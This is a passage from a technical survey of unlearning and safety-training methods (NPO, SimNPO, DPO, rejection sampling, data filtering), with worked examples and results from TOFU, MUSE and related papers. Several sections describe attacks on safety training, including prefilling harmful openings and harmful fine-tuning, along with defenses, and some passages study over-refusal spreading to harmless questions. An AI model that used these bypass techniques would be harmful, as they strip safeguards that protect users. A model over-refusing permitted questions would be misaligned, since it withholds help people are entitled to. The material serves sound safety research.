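|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.002 | practically 0 |

If training cuts the probability of "Halvorsen" from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the probabilities of the other eleven words unchanged, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely. At β = 1, the penalty on all twelve words then falls to 0.2% of its original strength, which is good if the name was the only problem.

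This is a bad result if the model also needed to unlearn "March". The drop in the name's probability has nearly ended the pressure on the month, even though the month may be as likely as ever given the name. A user who already knows the name and asks for the date may still get it.

The weight would also be the same if every word had become slightly less likely. If each of the twelve words falls to 56% of its original probability, the penalty fades just as much, but the model still produces "Halvorsen" 28% of the time at that point in the sentence. In a 100-token response, a 7% fall in each token's probability is enough to make the penalty fade this much.

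A low β keeps the penalty strong for longer, on the ordinary words as well as the name. At β = 0.1, the probability of every token in a 100-token response has to fall by about half before W drops to 0.002. No choice of β gives the name a different weight from the ordinary words, because W depends only on the product of all the probabilities.

Giving each token its own weight, or its own comparison with the reference model, weakens this coupling. Yüce and colleagues added learned token weights to NPO and DPO, and both methods then balanced forgetting and retention better.

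### How fast the model moves away

*Negative Preference Optimization* also proves that NPO moves a model away from its starting point far more slowly than gradient ascent does. The proof covers binary logistic regression, a model that chooses between two labels using a weighted sum of its inputs. It assumes that:

- there are no more examples to forget than input dimensions, and the examples are linearly independent
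- the inputs and the starting parameters are bounded in size, and no input is close to zero
- any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, so unlearning one example hardly changes the prediction for another
- training uses plain gradient descent, with a step size of at most 1 for NPO.

Under these conditions, the change in the logits on the forget set grows in proportion to the number of steps t with gradient ascent, and to log t with NPO.

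Once a label is improbable, gradient ascent keeps lowering its logit at a nearly constant rate, while NPO slows down. If b is the total drop in the logit after training time t, then b grows like t under gradient ascent. NPO's weight on the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−βb), so, ignoring constants, b grows like (1/β) log(1 + βt). After 10,000 steps of size 1, gradient ascent has lowered the logit by 10,000, and NPO with β = 0.1 has lowered it by about 69.

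Each example in the theorem has one label, so the result doesn't cover the case where many tokens share a weight. The orthogonality assumption is also far from true in a language model, where an unwanted sentence and a harmless one share most of their grammar. And NPO still diverges in the theorem's setting, because log t grows without limit.

The experiments on TOFU gave more direct support and were a clear advance in 2024. On the 5% split, only versions of NPO got forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% split, only NPO with retain-set training did so while keeping most of the model's utility. This combination also passed 0.05 when the model had to forget 20% and 30% of the authors, but at 50% it reached only about 0.001 with the standard settings. When the researchers raised the weight on the retain loss to 5 for the 50% split and 12 for a 90% split, forget quality passed 0.05 on both and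 utility stayed above 0.55. For every split above 10%, however, they computed forget quality on the questions from the 10% split.

The retain data improved forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% split, forget quality rose as the weight on the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, but had fallen again at a weight of 5. The paper conjectures that retain-set training preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the facts that fill them. If so, part of NPO's success came from the retain data, which raised the probability of ordinary words back up while the probability of names and dates fell.

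### SimNPO

NPO's weight starts at 1 for every response, so its first updates are the same as gradient ascent's. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) found that most weights stayed close to 1 during the first pass over the TOFU forget set, and that utility dropped sharply during this period.

Fan and colleagues also objected to measuring progress against the reference model. Suppose two responses both have a probability of 0.01 now, but one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.02. At β = 1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.02 and the second 0.67. The response the model had memorised gets about a thirtieth of the weight, although both are equally likely to appear. When they split a forget set by how strongly the model had memorised it, NPO's forget quality on the strongly memorised part was close to zero.

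Simply deleting π_ref from NPO's weight would leave W = 2, a constant, and so bring back gradient ascent. Their method, SimNPO, also divides the response's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|:

−(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y | x) − γ )

The margin γ is usually zero. The coefficient at every position is then −w, where

w = (1/|y|) × 2π^(β/|y|) / (1 + π^(β/|y|))

π^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.77 for the Halvorsen answer. If the name becomes a thousand times less likely, the mean falls to 0.43. At β = 1, w falls by only about 30%, while NPO's weight falls by 99.8%. Because of the averaging, a drop in one token's probability reduces the penalty on the others much less. However, all twelve words still share a coefficient, so training also keeps penalizing the ordinary ones.

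On the 5% split of TOFU, Fan and colleagues reported these results, with retain-set training in every penalty except plain gradient ascent:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Trained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
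| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The gap between 0.79 and 0.99 is weak evidence for SimNPO, because both p-values are far above 0.05. The last column is more worrying: after either method, the model's answers about authors it should still know about match the reference answers only about half as well as before. The utility scores still look close to the original, partly because small gains elsewhere, such as in the probability of correct answers about real authors, offset part of this loss.

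Fan and colleagues argue that response length is another weakness of NPO. Its forget quality was 0.58 on the half of the forget set with the shortest answers and 0.81 on the other half. These values are also well above 0.05, so they aren't much evidence of failure. A better argument for length normalisation is that gradient ascent with retain-set training also improved when the only change was to divide each response's loss by its length.

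They also used MUSE, a benchmark that separates reproducing a text from answering questions about it. On news articles, NPO cut the score for verbatim reproduction from 58.3 to 2.5, and SimNPO cut it to 2.3. Scores on questions about the same articles fell much less, from 62.9 to 56.9 with NPO and to 44.8 with SimNPO. A model that never saw the articles scored 33.3. Both methods made the exact wording improbable but left much of the knowledge in it available through questions.

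Readers can't tell from the name SimNPO whether a study used a retain objective. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues trained on a retain set throughout.

### What a preferred response adds

A developer who wants the model to refuse can use DPO as it stands, with a refusal as the preferred response and the unwanted answer as the rejected one. The gradient has one weight per pair:

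β σ( β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] )

DPO applies the same weight to every token in both responses, with a positive sign for the refusal and a negative sign for the unwanted answer. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate, much as gradient ascent does.

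DPO shifts the removed probability toward the refusal. Suppose the model begins its reply with "The" 80% of the time and "I" 1% of the time, the dispreferred response begins with "The", and the preferred response is "I don't know". Gradient ascent lowers the logit of "The" by 0.2 and raises that of "I" by only 0.01. DPO, apart from a common weight, lowers the logit of "The" by 1, raises that of "I" by 1, and leaves every other logit unchanged. The other logits stay exactly unchanged only at the first token, because the two responses have different contexts after that.

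In *Negative Preference Optimization*, DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer made the model give that reply even to questions about common knowledge. Forget quality stayed below 0.05 on the 5% and 10% splits. The paper accepts that such replies may be tolerable for a developer who only wants to block certain output. They don't meet TOFU's stricter standard, because a model that had never heard of TOFU's fictional authors would usually guess.

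DPO doesn't guarantee that the refusal becomes likely, either. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) points out that a loss on the difference between two responses doesn't specify the probability of either one, so both probabilities can fall.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found a related problem in the shared weight. Suppressing the unwanted answer can nearly stop training on the refusal, even if the refusal is no more likely than before. At β = 0.1, if the unwanted answer becomes 10³⁰ times less likely, the push on the refusal falls to 0.2% of its initial strength.

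Their alternative trains on the refusal with the ordinary loss, whose coefficient stays at 1, and separately applies NPO to the harmful answer. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the method reduced the success of several kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests.

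### Why safety training stays near the start

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the most common use of whole-response signals against unwanted output. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in a response this training takes effect. They generated harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and measured the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

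A refusal's effect comes mostly from its first words. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make it start one.

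The protection is correspondingly weak. The Llama chat model almost never gave a harmful reply when it generated its own opening. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given forty tokens, 57% of the time.

Qi and colleagues explain the weakness with an extreme case. If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has probability zero, even if the model would be certain to complete it once given that token. The NPO and DPO weights would then also be zero, so neither loss would further reduce the probability of the remaining tokens, where the dangerous content is.

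The shared weight can't be the whole explanation for shallow changes. Ordinary training on refusals can also produce them, even though it gives every token a fixed coefficient of 1. Qi and colleagues point to the training text. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer, and in RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

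Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical explanations. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues argue that later tokens teach the model little because it can already predict them. After "I cannot", the rest of a standard refusal is likely, so 1 − p is small and the logits barely move. They prove that ordinary training and DPO both leave later positions nearly unchanged if the base model gives every later token a probability close to 1, the gradients are bounded, and the step size is small enough for the number of steps. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out, and Lyu and colleagues present the data as support for a softer version of the assumption about probabilities.

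In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) analyses training on responses that the model generates itself and that each get a single harm score. Suppose the first word determines the score, so that every reply beginning with "Sure" counts as equally harmful. After "Sure", training pushes down each possible next word as often as the model samples it. These pushes cancel exactly on average, so the later positions get no signal. Young proves this for any number of opening tokens that fully determine the harm, and shows that the signal is weak where later tokens affect the score only slightly.

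DPO normally trains on a fixed set of responses, so the same cancellation doesn't occur from one update to the next, but it does occur in DPO's ideal solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a formula that contains the factor exp(r/β). If the opening alone decides the reward, this factor is the same for every continuation, so it cancels and the model continues that opening exactly as the reference model would.

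*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise blames the fact that ordinary training, RLHF and DPO all compute their losses token by token along the response. According to the paper, early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on shorter chains of earlier text.

Changing the training text helps a great deal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and in half of the cases they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained it on harmless instructions to preserve its usual behaviour. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model's divergence from the base model also extended much deeper into harmful answers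 than before. Its win rate against an older model on general helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training used the ordinary loss on the refusal, so the improvement came from the contexts in which the model was trained to refuse.

Young derives a similar remedy, a bonus that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of words that begin a refusal, at any point in a harmful answer. Adding 3, for example, would raise such a word's probability from 1% to about 17%.

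The order of training can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged curriculum by measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. Standard DPO therefore affected later tokens, which fits Young's weak-signal result better than the exact zero.

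Treating each token position separately can also protect safety training from later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that compares each token's probability with the probability under the original model, and weakens the training on that token as its probability rises above the original model's. With the tightest limits on the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%.

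As of October 2026, researchers still treated shallow safety training as normal for language models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before replying. The change from training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. It was still concentrated around the point that settles the outcome, as Young's analysis would predict, but that point was no longer in the opening words.

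## Training only on acceptable text: rejection sampling, refusals and filtering

Rejection-based methods avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause, because they never directly push the probability of any text down. For a model that is already trained, the usual version is rejection sampling fine-tuning. The developer:

1. has the model write several responses to each prompt
2. scores each response with a classifier, a judge model or a program
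3. discards the responses that fail
4. trains the model on the rest with the ordinary loss.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. The name comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples from a simple distribution and discarding those that fail a test, so that the rest follow a more complicated distribution.

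### What a perfect filter does to each word

Suppose that the model names Halvorsen in half of its answers to the transplant question, writes that the records do not give the name in 30%, and declines to discuss patients in 20%. A perfect filter accepts the last two kinds of answer. If the developer has unlimited samples and the model fits them exactly, the probabilities of these two become 60% and 40%, so the odds between them are still 3 to 2. In general,

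p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z for an acceptable response y, and 0 for any other

where Z is the share of the original model's responses that pass. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that this is the closest distribution to the original, in KL divergence, that contains only acceptable responses. The divergence is −log Z, or 0.69 when half of the responses pass.

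Every token of an accepted response has a coefficient of +1, but the probabilities do not all change by the same amount. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the new distribution token by token. By Bayes' rule,

new probability = old probability × (chance of acceptance after the token) / (chance of acceptance before it)

Suppose the model continues "The clinic's records" with "show" 80% of the time and "do" 20% of the time. Half of the "show" responses name Halvorsen and are rejected, while all of the "do" responses are accepted, so the chance of acceptance before this word is 0.6. Training lowers the probability of "show" to 0.8 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.67 and raises that of "do" to 0.33. Later, after "show that", the probability of the name drops from 0.5 to zero and that of every other token doubles. Where all continuations are equally acceptable, the updates from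 different responses cancel on average and the probabilities stay the same. Training therefore changes the probabilities of the words that affect acceptance, even though the label applies to the whole response. Gradient ascent on a fixed copy of the Halvorsen answer would also have lowered the probabilities of "received" and "transplant".

Russo proves that the relative gain in acceptance from each choice of token equals the variance of the acceptance chance across the possible tokens, divided by the square of its mean. For "show" and "do" this is 0.11, which matches the rise in acceptance from 0.60 to 0.67. The method therefore does little if acceptance hardly depends on what the model writes. If a judge approves 50.5% of harmless answers and 49.5% of harmful ones, and the model writes both equally often, one round lowers the harmful share only from 50% to 49.5%. According to Russo, when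 the method fails, it typically leaves the model almost unchanged rather than making it worse.

That guarantee assumes exact training, but real training is approximate. Russo shows that if a model's loss per response is Δ above the lowest possible, its acceptance rate is within √(Δ/2) of the ideal. By this bound, an excess of 0.02 (0.0002 per token in a 100-token response) could leave up to 10% of responses unacceptable. If the filter is perfect, the unacceptable share is also at most 1 − e^(−Δ), a tighter bound that gives 2%.

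Reinforcement learning against the same filter has nearly the same target, but Kruszewski and colleagues argue that it tends to concentrate on a few acceptable responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write formal proofs. On one problem, the version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, wrote the same proof sixteen times. Training with a loss closer to that of rejection sampling produced more varied proofs and gave the highest chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, but the resulting model was less likely to succeed on a single attempt.

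### What the filter misses

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are bad and the filter misses a tenth of them. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts all 800 good ones and 20 bad ones. A model that fits these 820 exactly will produce bad outputs about 2.4% of the time (20/820). All of them will be phrasings the filter misses, such as an answer that identifies Halvorsen by occupation and village when the filter searches only for the name. These phrasings made up 2% of the original model's outputs, so training has made them slightly more common.

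A second round with the same filter changes nothing, because the filter now accepts everything. A test that uses the same filter would also miss the bad outputs that remain. If the misses are random instead, as with a judge that occasionally errs on any kind of response, a second round cuts the share of bad outputs to 0.25%.

Wrongly rejecting good outputs increases the share of bad ones that remains. If the filter also rejects a quarter of the good outputs, the bad share after one round is 20/620, or 3.2%. Uneven mistakes also change which good outputs the model tends to produce. A toxicity filter that rejects half of the harmless sentences about a minority group, but few other harmless sentences, roughly halves the odds of the model mentioning that group harmlessly.

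Acceptable responses can also be scarce on the prompts where the model most needs them. *Is it RL or Data?* notes that the number of training examples from each prompt rises with the original model's pass rate. With 192 attempts per prompt, a prompt with a 99% pass rate supplies about 190 examples, while one with a 1% pass rate supplies about two. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that, on hard problems, dropping the failures keeps training stable but wastes what the model could have learned from them. ReST-EM, an earlier method, repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training a few times, which can help once the first round has made good responses more frequent.

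Many filters score responses instead of giving a yes or no. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates a classical result about such scores. If the developer accepts each sample with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is its score and r_max is the highest possible score, the accepted samples follow the ideal distribution for RLHF from which DPO starts, with α in place of β. This can reject nearly every sample. At α = 0.1, for example, a response that scores 0.5 below the maximum is accepted only 0.7% of the time. Developers therefore often keep the best of a fixed number of responses instead. This favours the highest-scoring responses, so it changes the relative odds among acceptable ones.

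### Refusals

In supervised refusal training, the developer writes the acceptable response instead of sampling it from the model. The training data pairs prompts the model shouldn't answer with replies such as "I don't know", and usually also includes ordinary prompts with useful answers. The loss is again the ordinary one. Unlike rejection sampling, this doesn't preserve the odds between acceptable responses. A refusal that the model almost never gave can become its standard reply, even if it could have given other harmless replies. The change can also be as shallow as the one Qi and colleagues found in safety-trained models, so that the name is still likely once an answer has begun.

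Refusals can also spread to questions the model should answer, since a few hundred examples don't determine which feature of a prompt should trigger a refusal. Rathi and Radford tested this by training 1.8-billion-parameter chat models, with three random seeds, to give one-sentence refusals to consumer health questions and normal answers to Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They then counted refusals on new prompts from both sets.

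Refusals depended on how medical text had been handled in pretraining. The model that saw a placeholder in place of every medical token refused twice as many health questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more Alpaca prompts. The model trained with masked loss refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one and also answered Alpaca prompts normally. But the model pretrained on data with entire medical documents removed refused Alpaca prompts almost as often as health questions.

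Rathi and Radford suggest that the placeholder model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would explain why their filtered models could separate medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer would probably have more trouble getting refusals on one of those subjects and answers on the other than getting refusals on medicine as a whole.

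These results provide little evidence about how models handle harmless questions close to the forbidden topic. Rathi and Radford removed medical questions from Alpaca, so most of the remaining prompts were easy to distinguish from the health questions. A model could pass this test and still refuse to explain how a cell divides. DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer did cause models to refuse common-knowledge questions.

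### Five alternatives to ordinary pretraining

A developer can also filter out unwanted text before the model learns it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, and tried to keep them from producing toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide.

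Automatic tools scored each sentence of prose and each line of code, but the filter discarded whole documents whose average score was too low. It could therefore keep a toxic sentence in a long document, and it removed harmless sentences from documents with many toxic ones. The filtered model trained on the remaining documents several times, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

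Conditional training keeps all the text and labels it by quality. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, trained normally on the result, and started generation with the "good" marker. Their unlikelihood objective instead penalised every token of a bad sentence. Two reward-weighted losses gave all text a positive weight, with larger weights for better-scoring text. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, based each token's weight on the score minus the model's own prediction of that score.

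Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141 over 4,096 samples, and conditional training lowered this to 0.0011. Conditional training also did best on personal information, with filtering second. Filtering did best on code style. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity substantially but barely helped on the other two tasks. The reward-weighted losses helped only slightly on any task.

To measure the damage to general ability, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the prose models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

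| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Filtering lowered the score by only about one point here. It did worse on KL divergence from GPT-3, where it had the largest penalty of any method on personal information and code. But when the model had 100 attempts at programming problems, filtering was the only alternative that matched ordinary training. Conditional training reduced the variety of words across samples, and filtering did so to a lesser extent. The other three methods slightly increased repetition within samples.

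Korbak and colleagues also used another model to search for prompts that provoke unwanted text. After ten rounds, unlikelihood was by a wide margin the most robust method for toxicity, but it was the least robust for personal information, possibly because a sentence containing a phone number consists mostly of ordinary words, and much of the penalty falls on those words instead of the number.

The same tools labelled the training data and scored the results, so any toxic or private text they missed counted as a success. The scores still show that starting conditional training early helped. A model trained conditionally from the beginning produced 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for a model trained normally for the first half and conditionally for the second.

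Korbak and colleagues mention that later work got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak treats both pretraining and fine-tuning methods as ways of conditioning a model's distribution on human preferences, which is also what a perfect filter does. Research on filtering has since moved from style and toxicity towards dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents was ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtering was not effective when an attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt.

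### Documents, lines and tokens

Removing a whole document because of one passage wastes the rest of it. *FLUX* (2026), a project on pretraining data, found that filtering offensive words by line instead of by document kept more text and gave better models. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain for coding agents. Training only on successful runs raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points. Including failed runs too, but masking the loss on their mistaken steps, raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%.

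Rathi and Radford tested how well this removes knowledge. In their medical experiments, they trained on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. They labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, and had language models select 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one, so the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the full training set.

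Token filtering consistently did less damage to biology ability than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability, as the share of all tokens removed varied from 3% to 50%. This advantage probably came from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and not from better labels, because the document classifier was more accurate at its own task than the token classifier. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.94 compared with 0.89.

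At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders for medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered models answered health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their scores fell slightly on biology but not on other subjects.

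Token-level filters can be trained on coarser labels. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, although the difference grew with model size.

### Adding a penalty to the filter

Filtering has no term that acts on the unwanted text, so the model can still pick up some of the subject from what remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether adding a negative gradient helps. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted medical text as well as an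 unfiltered model. For the largest models, with losses relative to the unfiltered one:

| Method | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology answers | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

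Gradient ascent made the knowledge about twenty times harder to restore than document filtering alone did, with little general damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this works because ordinary training continues between the penalties and supports useful predictions elsewhere. Gradient ascent also gave a better trade-off than six other losses, including a version that stopped penalising a token once its probability fell below that of a uniform guess. The ascent steps and ordinary training steps needed separate optimizer states, which are the running averages of past gradients that shape each update. Sharing these states in a 113-million-parameter model increased the damage to biology text from 0.57 to 25.60, with no gain in resistance.

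The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi ran the attack for longer, the model trained with gradient ascent was no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered one. In their experiments, token filtering was only about twice as resistant as document filtering, compared with almost nine times in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

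Glarou and Jaggi also compared penalising whole medical documents with penalising only the medical tokens in them. At 113 million parameters, gradient ascent on whole documents took 3.05 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. Two token-level versions took 2.4 and 2.9 times as much, and Glarou and Jaggi report that these versions did less damage to the model's performance on biology. They think errors in the token labels may partly explain the lower resistance to fine-tuning. The penalised documents were also the most medical in the collection, so they contained little harmless text to spare. Glarou and Jaggi expect token selection to be more useful on documents that cover more varied subjects.

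## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so any probability a penalty takes from one token goes to others. The developer rarely chooses which tokens gain it. That depends on the softmax function and on the parameters that different contexts share, and the probability can end up on text that is no better than the penalized text.

### One step on three tokens

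Suppose that after "The clinic gave its first transplant to" a model has only three candidates: "a" with a probability of 0.70, "one" with 0.29 and "Halvorsen" with 0.01. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the logits lowers the logit of "Halvorsen" by 0.99 and raises those of "a" and "one" by 0.70 and 0.29. An unlikelihood step of the same size lowers the name's logit by 0.01 and raises the other two by 0.007 and 0.003. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

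| Token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.70 | 0.783 | 0.701 |
| "one" | 0.29 | 0.215 | 0.289 |
| "Halvorsen" | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0098 |

A gradient ascent step lowers the probability of "one" by a quarter, although nothing is wrong with that word. The step raises its logit but raises the logit of "a" by more, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The probability of "a" rises by 0.083, and less than a tenth of that comes from the name. Five such steps lower "one" to 0.012 and raise "a" to 0.988. The unlikelihood step does almost no harm, but it also leaves the name about as likely as before.

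*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), a study of models that learn from other models, gives a formula for such changes. To a first approximation, the change in a token's probability is the product of the step size, the reward or penalty, the token's current probability, and a term that couples it to the token under training. For gradient ascent, this works out to a simple condition. If u is the penalised token, a small step raises the probability of another token i only if

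p(i) > Σᵥ p(v)² − p(u)

The right-hand side is 0.564 in the example, so "a" gains and "one" loses. If the developer penalised "a" instead, the right-hand side would be negative and both other tokens would gain. One full step from the same starting point would give 0.566 for "a", 0.423 for "one" and 0.011 for the name. Every other token gains whenever the penalised token is the most likely, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model divides nearly all its probability among a few tokens, penalising one of them moves its probability mostly to the others in that group.

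### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the flow of probability to the most likely token the "squeezing effect". They proved that gradient ascent on a simple classifier with a softmax output always lowers the probability of the penalised label and raises that of the most likely other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution.

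They demonstrated this with 50 labels. When all the labels started about equally likely, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then started from a distribution in which labels 5 to 11 had most of the probability. Penalising label 11, the most likely, moved probability to labels 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. But when they penalised label 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, label 11 gained a lot of probability and every other label lost some. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 labels. Language models choose among far more than 1,000 tokens, most of them very improbable.

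The effect is worst for unlikely text because gradient ascent lowers a token's logit with nearly full force even when its probability is only 0.00001 and can barely fall further. The other logits rise by the same total amount, and most of that increase goes to the top token. The probability the top token gains must then come almost entirely from the remaining tokens.

Preference datasets often contain text the model assigns low probability, since people or other models wrote the responses. In unlearning, by contrast, the model has memorised the forget set and assigns it high probability. The first updates should therefore spread the removed probability fairly widely, and squeezing should set in as the text becomes improbable. That would fit the TOFU run in which forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then collapsed. NPO reduces this danger because the weight on its updates fades as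 the text becomes less likely.

### How an update reaches other contexts

The example above moved the logits directly, but training changes parameters, and every context uses the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of one small update into three factors:

Δ log p(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u)

Here x_u is the context in the training example, x_o is any other context, and η is the learning rate. G is the push on the logits at the trained position. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly the same parameters affect the logits in both contexts. A adjusts for the requirement that the probabilities in x_o add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland extend this from one step to a whole training run by assuming that the relative influence between contexts stays fairly stable.

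Training in one context affects other contexts through the network's last layer. The model summarises each context as a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each token has its own list, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. When training lowers the logit of "Halvorsen" in one context, it subtracts a multiple of that context's hidden state from the unembedding of "Halvorsen". This update lowers the logit in another context in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' hidden states. If that product is 80% as large as the inner product of the trained context's hidden state with itself, the logit falls 80% as much in the second context. Changes to earlier layers also affect other contexts.

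A developer wants this to happen when the second context is a paraphrase, such as "The first transplant went to". But the same effect lowers the probability of the name in an article about a skier called Halvorsen, because K depends only on how the network represents the two contexts, not on whether they concern the same fact. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the problem with handwritten digits, where training on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to over-refusal, in which models trained to refuse harmful prompts also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. It analyzes only the first token of the reply.

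The harm from spillover depends on the token's probability in the other context. If "Halvorsen" has a probability of one in a million there, lowering its logit by 1 barely changes the probabilities of the other tokens. If "that" has a probability of 0.90, the same reduction lowers it to 0.77. Spillover should therefore do more damage when the penalty is on ordinary words than when it is on a rare name. Upward pushes spill over too. If gradient ascent raises the logit of "a" at the trained position, the logit also rises in similar contexts, including ones where "a" is ungrammatical.

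### What DPO did to every kind of response

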